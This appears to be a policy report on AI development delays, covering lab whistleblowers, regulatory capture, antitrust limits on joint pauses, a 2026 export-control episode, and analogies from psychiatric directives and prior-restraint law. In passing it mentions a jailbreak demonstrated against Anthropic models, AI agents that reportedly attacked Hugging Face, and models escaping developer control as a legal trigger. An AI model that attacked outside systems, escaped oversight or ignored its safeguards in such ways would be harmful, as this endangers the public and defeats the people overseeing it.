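On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous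 hotline and a new safety committee.

In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained clauses against criticizing the company, and said it was removing them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company must hold back. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns, and gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, including a failure to hold back.

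### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI. In posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

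He wanted more delay than either company had offered. In posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he wrote that avoiding a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also urged researchers at the companies to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves that the technology was coming anyway. He had already signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July appeal for tools to slow AI development if necessary.

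Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He said this left him with nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He lost the Anthropic shares because he left early, not because he criticized the company, whereas OpenAI's old agreements would have let OpenAI take shares away for criticism. Even so, a vesting date gives a worried employee a reason to stay for a few more months, and perhaps to keep quiet during that time.

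Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared for the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he also claimed that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit to fear in private. This kind of silence comes from a concern for appearances that does not depend on any waiting period or pause.

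Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". At least one senior employee therefore felt free to say this while still working there. A junior colleague might not, and we can't tell from public statements whether others kept quiet.

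### Staff who want more delay, and staff who want less

The comments on "Pacing the Frontier" show how much staff can disagree while signing the same statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the public list of signatories and all 70 of their comments, as copied on 28 July 2026. By then 1,134 people had signed, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google.

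| Signatory | Employer | View |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Carroll | OpenAI | The world may urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban |
| Francesca Surraco | Anthropic | Governments should impose binding oversight now |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | Companies should first be more open about training and internal use |
| John Schulman | Thinking Machines | Companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government does |
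| Grace Atwood | Anthropic | Companies should move effort to safety research, not do less research |
| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | The pace is not yet dangerous, but the option to slow down is worth having |
| Dylan Moore | OpenAI | The United States should not slow down while competitors advance |

Some signatories criticised their employers or the usual proposals for a pause. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many plans for a pause would concentrate control of AI. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly designed slowdown might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned one would be better than a panicked one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that signing did not necessarily mean agreement.

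These people were not defying management, though. Amodei signed, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It may have been more awkward for employees who thought the appeal foolish to say so than for supporters to sign it. There is some evidence that the support was real. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), Google engineer Robert O'Callahan wrote that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed every signatory he knew was sincere.

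About 24% of the signatories, 267 people, withheld their names. That is roughly half the share who did so in the "Right to Warn" letter, perhaps because those signatories were accusing their employers, while the later ones had their bosses' support. About 2% of the anonymous signatories left a comment, compared with over 7% of those who gave their names. The anonymous signatories may have feared that colleagues would recognise their opinions, or they may have cared less. The list doesn't show whether people withheld their names because they feared their employer or because they disliked publicity.

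The comments are weak evidence about staff who oppose delay altogether, because those people had no reason to sign. Moore, Sawyer and Hadfield were at most wary of slowing down, and each wrote under his own name. None of these accounts describes a company punishing or silencing an employee for wanting a shorter delay.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that companies never silence employees who think a delay is too long. Reporters look for employees who warn of danger, and are less likely to cover one who objects to a two-week wait. Employees who object to a delay also have less need of the press, since customers, investors and rivals already push the company to move faster, and they can go to work for a rival. But a company that had staked its reputation on a delay would have a motive to silence them too. They might be right that the delay is too long, for instance if it kept staff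 from using a better model to find security flaws.

### Did the delay cause the silence?

A company that silences staff during a delay might have done the same without one. OpenAI's exit agreements covered criticism of every kind, so staff would have faced them whether the company was rushing or waiting. The pressure Toner described did not depend on a delay either, since it followed criticism of a launch that OpenAI had not delayed.

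A delay is only partly responsible for secrecy about an unreleased model. A company would keep the model secret before launch anyway, but a four-month delay can add four months in which staff cannot publicly question the safety tests or the claim that more are needed. This can happen even if nobody intended the delay to silence anyone. The company could reduce the effect by announcing the delay when it starts and describing the dispute over testing in general terms, without revealing how the model works.

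A rule that halts a project can also silence people without anyone threatening them, because testers who dread the halt may play down what they find.

No case here shows a company adopting a delay to silence its staff or using one to punish a known objector. The clearest example of suppression, OpenAI's exit agreements, did not depend on a delay. But the evidence is limited, and Anthropic's 14-day rule is so new that a dispute over it has had almost no time to become public.

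### What protects an employee who speaks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. A developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. The law also protects reports that the developer has violated SB 53. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the problem.

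The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee's objection therefore reaches people above her manager. If the company retaliates and she wins in court, she can recover her legal fees.

SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably have to rely instead on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also does not protect statements to the press or on social media. Coxon may not have needed protection, because he had resigned and was not reporting a secret breach, but a colleague who posted the same things while still employed would be taking a risk.

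Whether SB 53 helps someone who reports a broken delay depends on where the company wrote the delay down. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so ending a wait early would break the law if that framework required the wait. Anthropic also has a policy separate from the document it files under SB 53. If its 14-day rule appears only in that policy or in an essay, an employee who reports a breach might have to show that the breach also posed a specific danger to the public, which is much harder than showing that somebody used the model before the 14 days were over.

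A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would cover contractors and both current and former employees, protect reports to Congress, and stop companies from using contracts to waive these rights. It would also protect people who report a serious danger that breaks no existing law, which matters because few laws govern AI development. The bill had not passed by the end of 2025, and if it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

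Embedded evaluators could give staff another way to raise concerns. The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, so an engineer could tell one of them in person that a supposedly exempt job had nothing to do with safety. But the published accounts of the arrangement include no promise that such a conversation would stay confidential. METR is neither a public authority nor part of the engineer's management, so SB 53's protection for reports might not cover her. The evaluators also use company laptops, so recording her name on one could expose her.

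Anthropic could fix much of this in its agreement with METR. The agreement could allow staff to discuss any safety concern with METR, bar managers from asking who had spoken to the evaluators, and let METR keep its interview notes on its own computers.

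## Can a delay be used against rivals, critics and the public?

Anthropic's engineers can argue with the people who set their company's waiting period. Rivals, outside critics and foreign governments have less chance to do so, and a delay may hurt them more than it hurts the company or government behind it. This imbalance is sometimes an unwanted side effect and sometimes the reason the proposer wants the delay.

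### How a rule can pay the company that asks for it

When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, he was using an idea from the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The New Indian Express treats this as an answer to President Trump, who asked in September when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. A leading company can profit from rules that cost it money without bankrupting it, if they hurt its rivals more.

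Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is about the same for any company. Under the policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, a developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder. Suppose this costs $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but 40% for one earning $50 million. A compulsory wait is also harder on the smaller company. During a 90-day wait, the larger company can keep selling its older models, while a start-up whose only product is unreleased has nothing to sell and still has to pay its staff.

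Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies this reasoning to embedded evaluators. Anthropic accepted them voluntarily and then called on governments to impose them on its competitors, which the Italian newspaper considers a classic way to raise rivals' costs. It borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which describes how preachers who want bars closed on Sundays and smugglers who profit from the closures support the same law. The newspaper thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, plays both roles.

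It is hard to tell whether a company's managers support a compulsory wait for safety or to harm a rival, because they would make the same safety argument either way. Suppose the wait would cost a leading company 5 and a smaller rival 12, and half of the rival's loss would go to the leader as new customers. The leader would gain 6 and lose 5, so it would profit from the law even if nobody became safer. Now suppose the leader's managers also care about safety. If they value the extra safety at 8, they would want the law even if no customers switched, because 8 − 5 = 3. The harm to the rival is then a side effect. If they value the extra safety at only 2, the law is worth −3 to them without the new customers and +3 with them, so they want it because of the harm to the rival.

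### Does the charge fit Anthropic?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that its proposed rules would exempt most small companies. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the June framework would cover a developer only if its models are very large and it has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. This largely answers the prediction in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* that the burdens would strangle new companies "in the cradle".

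It does not answer the whole charge, because the companies that threaten Anthropic are not small startups. For a challenger whose revenue has just passed $500 million, the $20 million would be 4% of revenue, a hundred times Anthropic's share in the example. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on research before it has any customers would also have to comply.

Anthropic has also imposed delays on itself that no rival has to match. The 14-day wait and the six-week postponement of pretraining slow the company down and bring it no customers, so they are evidence that its managers place some value on safety. They are weaker evidence of the motive for the compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, because that wait would restrict competitors too.

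The timing of Anthropic's share listing has increased the suspicion. Amodei published his first pacing essay while the company was preparing to list, and the second after it had listed at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Hot Air, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that by September Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had had two profitable quarters and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. If everyone slowed down, Anthropic might stay ahead. But the September essay also came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which Amodei gives as one of his reasons, so the timing fits either a commercial motive or a safety one.

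In his main objection, Karpf asks who should set the pace, and doubts that the AI industry should be allowed to police itself even if Amodei's fears are genuine. This criticism is stronger than most of the speculation about motives, because even a sincere chief executive will tend to notice the dangers that his own company has prepared for.

Similar doubts apply to the evaluators. The American Conservative alleges that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Hot Air claims that Anthropic and its associates control the whole network of safety institutions. METR found that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration, which is evidence against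 this claim. Still, it would be safer for a regulator, rather than the companies, to choose the evaluators.

The economist Alex Tabarrok offers a different defence, arguing that capture usually happens out of public view. Amodei made his case in long published essays, where anybody could attack it. But Anthropic also lobbied more quietly. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

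### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress a draft law on frontier AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The bill would also override some state laws.

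Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. AI companies could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The June framework had been stricter, according to The Decoder. It proposed evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

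Critics of the draft complained that it would do too little to restrain Anthropic, not that it would crush small companies. Zvi collects their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin objected that the Commerce Department would have to show in detail that nothing short of a suspension would prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Meanwhile, states would lose the power to halt a dangerous model. He concluded that the public would have less protection than under existing law. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the Frontier Act introduced in July.

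Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted at length in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework as legislation, and that Anthropic had taken the thresholds for damage and deaths from California law. He promised to narrow the clauses overriding state laws and conceded that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody uses the power. The draft left out Amodei's pacing ideas because Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law.

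The draft is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic uses delay against its rivals, because it would have made it harder to impose a compulsory delay on any developer, including OpenAI. It is better evidence for an older form of capture, in which an industry helps write weak rules for itself. Anthropic was publicly campaigning for slower frontier development while offering Congress a bill that didn't limit its pace. Anthropic may also have had a more sympathetic motive. Bullock observed that someone who took safety seriously might still want weaker emergency powers if they expected a president to abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had some reason to expect that, because the government had forced it to withdraw two models in June.

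### When companies agree to slow down together

Rival companies that agree to delay their products can harm the public even if the delay affects each company equally. Suppose three companies would each spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to take customers from the other two. If they all agree to wait a year, each postpones the expense and keeps selling its old model. Customers pay the same and go without the better product. Such an agreement might be a safety measure or an ordinary cartel, and the companies would call it a safety measure in either case.

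A joint pause by competing AI developers could violate American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but treat some kinds as illegal "per se", whatever their justification. Agreements between competitors simply to restrict output are illegal per se, and a court could put a joint pause in that category.

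Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, shows that legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment. He considers Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which one company's failed safety test leads the others to pause too. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor who orders the pauses are easier to defend than a pact among the companies, though one company's failed test still holds back another's products. A formal agreement among the companies is the riskiest option. To prove that an agreement exists, a prosecutor would use the same features that make a pause credible, such as notifying rivals, checking on them and punishing anyone who defects.

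Safety might not work as a defence either. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who had bought nothing from them. He doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court, since a company that lost may have to pay triple damages and face further suits from customers and state attorneys general.

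Amodei therefore asked Washington for an exemption. He wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support, and a footnote mentioned mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) says Amodei wanted a narrow waiver to let competitors discuss safety, which governments would only have to permit. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the subject of those discussions as joint limits on the pace of development. Permission to discuss limits is a much smaller concession than permission to enforce them. Holland & Knight lists what the limits might cover, including the computing power used in training and the use of AI to improve AI.

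Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies resisted the AI industry's request for an antitrust waiver, which they suspected would strengthen its largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Constantin notes that the EU could not easily grant a similar waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

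In posts on 14 September, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026), Altman argued that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to show the public that they were acting responsibly. OpenAI already writes a safety case before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly, and it can do this without asking a competitor. Altman was right about such measures and about embedded evaluators, which each company can accept alone. But a company acting alone cannot stop its rivals from overtaking it. The common capability limits that OpenAI proposed in November would need either an agreement, with the legal risk Felstead describes, or a law.

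Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution. If a statute required developers to stop at a certain threshold, they would be obeying the government instead of conspiring with each other. Without such a law, an earlier Lawfare article suggests, Congress could copy the antitrust exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. An exemption for sharing test results would be easier to defend than one for agreeing on release dates, because it would give companies less opportunity to protect their profits.

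### What Washington did in June 2026

A government can delay a rival or a critic more directly than any company can. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that provided for a review of up to 30 days before release. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

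| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 June | 26 June |
| Legal basis | Export-control order | None; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Stated reason | National security | OpenAI cited only the request |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody at first, then some "trusted" American organisations | A small group of partners known to the government |
| End | Controls lifted on 30 June, access from 1 July | Approval for a broad launch, reported on 8 July |

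The order required Anthropic to keep the models from foreign nationals, including its own staff outside the United States, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Anthropic switched the models off for everyone in response, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. The company had seen a demonstration of an alleged jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It found only minor weaknesses and said other widely available models had comparable ones. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, says the Commerce Department never explained the controls.

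The government relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected organisations. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, credited two weeks of joint work on analysing and approving Fable 5. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he wrote in his letter ending the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols and releases for these and future models. The restriction lasted less than three weeks, but Anthropic's obligation continued after it ended.

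### Was it retaliation?

Anthropic and the administration were already in a dispute that began over a contract for AI services on classified systems. The Pentagon had banned the company in February, and the government has since defended in court designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this history, the president's record of punishing opponents and the secrecy around the order leave little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt.

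The same think tank concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Mythos had serious hacking abilities, by Anthropic's account. OpenAI, which had signed a Pentagon contract, also had to hold back a model within two weeks. It received only a request, while Anthropic received an order. But Fable 5 was already on sale, whereas OpenAI could still narrow its launch. The reported terms for ending the controls concerned security and future releases, and did not require Anthropic to give way in the Pentagon dispute.

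The best evidence of unequal treatment would be Anthropic's claim that other companies' models were vulnerable to the same jailbreak. If they were, and they stayed on the market, the government would need to explain why it acted against only one company. But the claim is Anthropic's own, and the same weakness matters more in a model that is better at hacking. The record gives reason to suspect retaliation but does not establish it. Messages between officials, or the technical assessment behind the order, could show whether the order was retaliatory.

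### Licensing without a law

The Center for American Progress has a stronger case when it says the government created a licensing system without a law. A licence is permission a company needs before it acts. After 12 June, a developer knew the government could take a finished model off the market. OpenAI then showed officials its plans, limited its launch at their request and waited for their approval. No statute required any of this, and the executive order had disclaimed any such requirement. ARI, an American advocacy group, reaches the same conclusion in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

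In early August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for the most capable models but declined to publish it. A developer that cannot read the standard cannot show that it has met it, or cite it in court if it suspects unfair treatment. The think tank imagines a government secretly giving one political party a new model before an election and refusing the other. It also imagines officials blocking a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It has no evidence that either has happened.

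A system like this could also discourage criticism, because a company that will need approval for its next model has a reason to avoid criticizing the government. Altman publicly called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news" and said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". The government approved the wider launch less than two weeks later, so in this case open criticism did not stop a release. A smaller company might be less willing to take that risk, and outsiders would not know if it withheld criticism.

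Nearly all of these critics would accept the government having some power to stop a model. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to grant a temporary power, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. ARI asks for a clearly defined procedure. Zvi thinks officials must be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing the case, provided the company can quickly challenge the decision in court. That seems a better balance than Anthropic's draft, under which the department would have to meet a high standard of proof before a judge could act. It also seems better than what happened in June, when Anthropic had to negotiate its way out. Courts place special limits on government orders that stop speech before publication, and those limits may matter here.

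### People outside the talks

Developers of open models publish their weights, and their defenders most often accuse companies that sell closed models of wanting to eliminate them through regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to letting drug companies design the approval process for cheap generic copies and make it so expensive that none reach the market. It adds that he told the Senate that open-source models were on a "very dangerous path".

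Some rules would treat open and closed models alike on paper but prohibit open ones in practice. If a law required developers to be able to withdraw a model, or to screen every request, nobody who published weights could comply. Open developers could still comply with a requirement to test models before release, and the case for testing is even stronger with open weights because no one can recall them if the developer has missed something. A closed developer could support a testing requirement in good faith and still profit from it. Its support would be more suspicious if it also opposed the release of open models that had passed the test.

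Researchers without access cannot check whether a delay is justified. In June, outside specialists could test neither the government's view nor Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak revealed only minor weaknesses, because the order had led the company to switch the models off. Giving a few independent researchers access throughout a restriction would add little danger and would let them judge which side was right.

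Foreign customers also lost access in June, although they had no part in the quarrel. Zvi believes the episode permanently damaged relations with American allies and American technology's reputation for reliability. Countries without a frontier company have no obvious place in Amodei's three steps. A hospital in Kenya or Brazil might wait longer for a better model, and its government would have no say in how long.

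China complains that the September proposal was aimed at China. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times accused the proposal's supporters of trying to slow Chinese AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", and to keep China out of global AI governance. The complaint is partly accurate. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", and he wanted tighter chip controls to protect that lead. But the plan also invites China to negotiate, and the Global Times, as a state-backed newspaper, has its own reasons to make the accusation.

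Amodei's plan could burden small American companies as a side effect, but its chip controls are meant to hold China back, and Amodei says so openly. His reason is that a slowdown in one country might hand the lead to an authoritarian state. The Chinese government can understand that reason and still refuse to treat the plan as a neutral safety measure.

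## How can self-binding be told from suppression?

Amodei openly wants chip controls to hold China back. Most delays are harder to classify, because one rule can restrain both its maker and somebody else, and its maker will call it caution either way. Psychiatrists and American judges have dealt with versions of this problem for decades. Psychiatrists ask when a patient's earlier decision may override her present one, and judges ask how long a government may delay a publication while it decides whether to forbid it.

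### A patient who overrules her later self

A person with bipolar disorder may know from experience that in a manic episode she will refuse treatment, spend her savings and regret it afterwards. A self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, lets her consent in advance to involuntary admission and treatment in a future crisis. She can sign an ordinary advance directive alone and change it later, but according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, she signs a self-binding one with a member of her treatment team and cannot revoke it in the circumstances it covers.

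Advocates have promoted self-binding directives since the 1970s, according to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, and some places in Europe, North America and Australasia now provide for them in law. The Netherlands has done so since 2008 and updated its rules in 2020. German law makes advance directives binding but does not explicitly provide for self-binding ones.

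Four safeguards would help to stop doctors from using a directive to control an inconvenient patient. She should be competent when she signs, because otherwise the document may record somebody else's wishes. The directive should name its triggers, such as four nights without sleep followed by heavy spending, so that an ordinary quarrel with her doctor does not set it off. Someone independent of the treatment team should confirm that she is in the state she described. And the directive should expire after a set time, because her illness, the treatments and her views may change.

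Independent assessment is difficult even for an honest assessor. A self-binding directive for bipolar disorder is most useful if clinicians act early, before the patient has spent her money, but she may still be able to decide for herself then. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* calls this the main concern about such directives. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* adds that doctors would usually enforce such a contract while the patient was most likely still legally competent.

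Research on how self-binding directives work in practice is thin. Two papers from 2023 share the title *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. In one, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed Dutch patients and professionals because there was little data on the views of people who had experience with directives. In the other, Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues compared studies of patients, professionals and others in three European countries. Studies of opinion and experience can show what people hope for and fear, but not whether directives prevent more harm than they cause.

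An AI company that wants to end a waiting period early resembles a psychiatric patient who is still competent. Its managers can reason well, and no doctor can certify that competition has impaired their judgement. The psychiatric model therefore gives some support to a delay that a company chose for itself, with triggers it named beforehand, but none to imposing the same delay on a rival that never agreed to it.

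### A censor who has to hurry

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which officials stop speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre owner, challenged Maryland's film censorship by refusing to submit *Revenge at Daybreak*, a French film about the Irish revolution of 1916, to the state's censors. The film was unobjectionable, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Freedman v. Maryland*, so the case was about the censorship procedure.

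The U.S. Supreme Court struck the procedure down in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and set three conditions for any replacement. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Any restraint before a court has ruled must only preserve the status quo, for the shortest period compatible with sound judicial procedure. And a court must reach a final decision promptly. Maryland's procedure met none of them. As the Court described it, a cinema owner had to start the lawsuit himself and persuade the judges, the film stayed banned until they ruled, and the law did not require them to rule promptly.

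Three years later, in a case from Illinois, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a film ordinance because it gave officials 50 to 57 days to finish their own process before going to court and did not ensure a prompt decision by the trial judge.

In psychiatry, a patient who signed a directive bears the burden of proof when she wants to override her earlier decision, whereas the *Freedman* rules place that burden on a censor who wants to hold up someone who agreed to nothing. Likewise, a developer should have to give reasons for leaving its own waiting period early, and a government should have to give reasons for keeping somebody else waiting. Calling both delays "precommitments" hides the difference in who has to justify what.

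### Does this law reach AI models?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply the *Freedman* conditions to AI. They consider laws that would require government approval before a developer sold access to a model or published its weights. They argue that courts would probably accept such laws even if the Constitution protects AI as speech, provided that the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, courts can review the decision, and the government has to justify a refusal.

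A law might not need these safeguards if it were "content-neutral", meaning it regulated the time, place or manner of speech and not its subject. A test of whether a model seeks power for itself might count as neutral. A test of whether it will write instructions for a biological weapon is harder to call neutral, because officials would be judging a text. If it weren't neutral, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

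Legal scholars disagree about how much of an AI model counts as speech. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which only instruct a machine. Bartholdi (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that the amendment protects a model's answers, because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source and companies make editorial choices when they train a model. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users cannot claim a right to receive it.

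Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, asks instead whether a restriction affects human speakers, writers, viewers or readers. He distinguishes between restrictions aimed at a viewpoint, at a subject, and at neither. This approach is the most useful for judging a delay. If officials held back a model because it criticised the president, they would wrong its readers whether or not the model had any rights.

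The closest court case to the events of June 2026 also concerned export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to distribute encryption software, but American rules required a licence to export it. Judge Fletcher (1999) held for a federal appeals court in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate safeguards. But the court withdrew the opinion later that year (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*), so it is not binding. Mark and Scher also read it narrowly, as protecting code that a scholar used to communicate with other scholars.

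A government order to keep AI research secret would face a stricter standard. Mark and Scher explain that to stop someone from publishing research, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge used this reasoning to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject. A restraint on one publisher, like OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, achieves little once someone else can supply the same thing.

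*Freedman* is only an analogy for a company's own waiting period, because the First Amendment restricts governments. It is also a loose analogy for the 60- to 90-day law. That wait is longer than the 57 days the Supreme Court rejected, but the Illinois officials used their time to decide whether the public could see a particular film. Amodei's wait would apply to every model that met the definition and would stop only the use of those models to build other models.

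### Eight questions about a delay

This report draws the eight questions below from these two fields and the theory of self-binding. They are not an established legal or medical test.

1. Whom does the delay bind?
2. Does its maker expect a lapse, or face a disagreement?
3. Did its maker choose the trigger before knowing the stakes?
4. Does it expire unless somebody renews it?
5. Who decides that it ends?
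6. Who pays for it?
7. Can outsiders check it?
8. Can the people it affects speak and appeal in the meantime?

One way to tell self-binding from suppression is to look at whom the delay binds. A delay that binds the people who set it needs less defence, because people can give up their own freedom more easily than they can justify taking away someone else's. However, a commitment that formally binds only its maker can still be meant to influence others. Schelling's house buyer bound only himself, but he did it to make the seller accept his price.

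A commitment device protects someone from a lapse, but, as Waldron objected, it merely overrules someone who has disagreed all along. An outsider may still mistake a refusal made for good reasons for a lapse. Suppose a patient signs a directive to be given a drug even if she refuses it in a crisis, and then learns that the drug is damaging her kidneys. Her refusal in the next crisis will look exactly like the one she anticipated when she signed.

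One test is when the rule's maker chose its trigger. Someone who writes a rule before knowing which model it will affect has little chance to aim it at a rival or exempt a favourite. Failing this test doesn't prove suppression, because an honest response to a surprise fails it too. Anthropic's safety team asked for extra checks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet just before the launch, for example, but it was not suppressing anyone.

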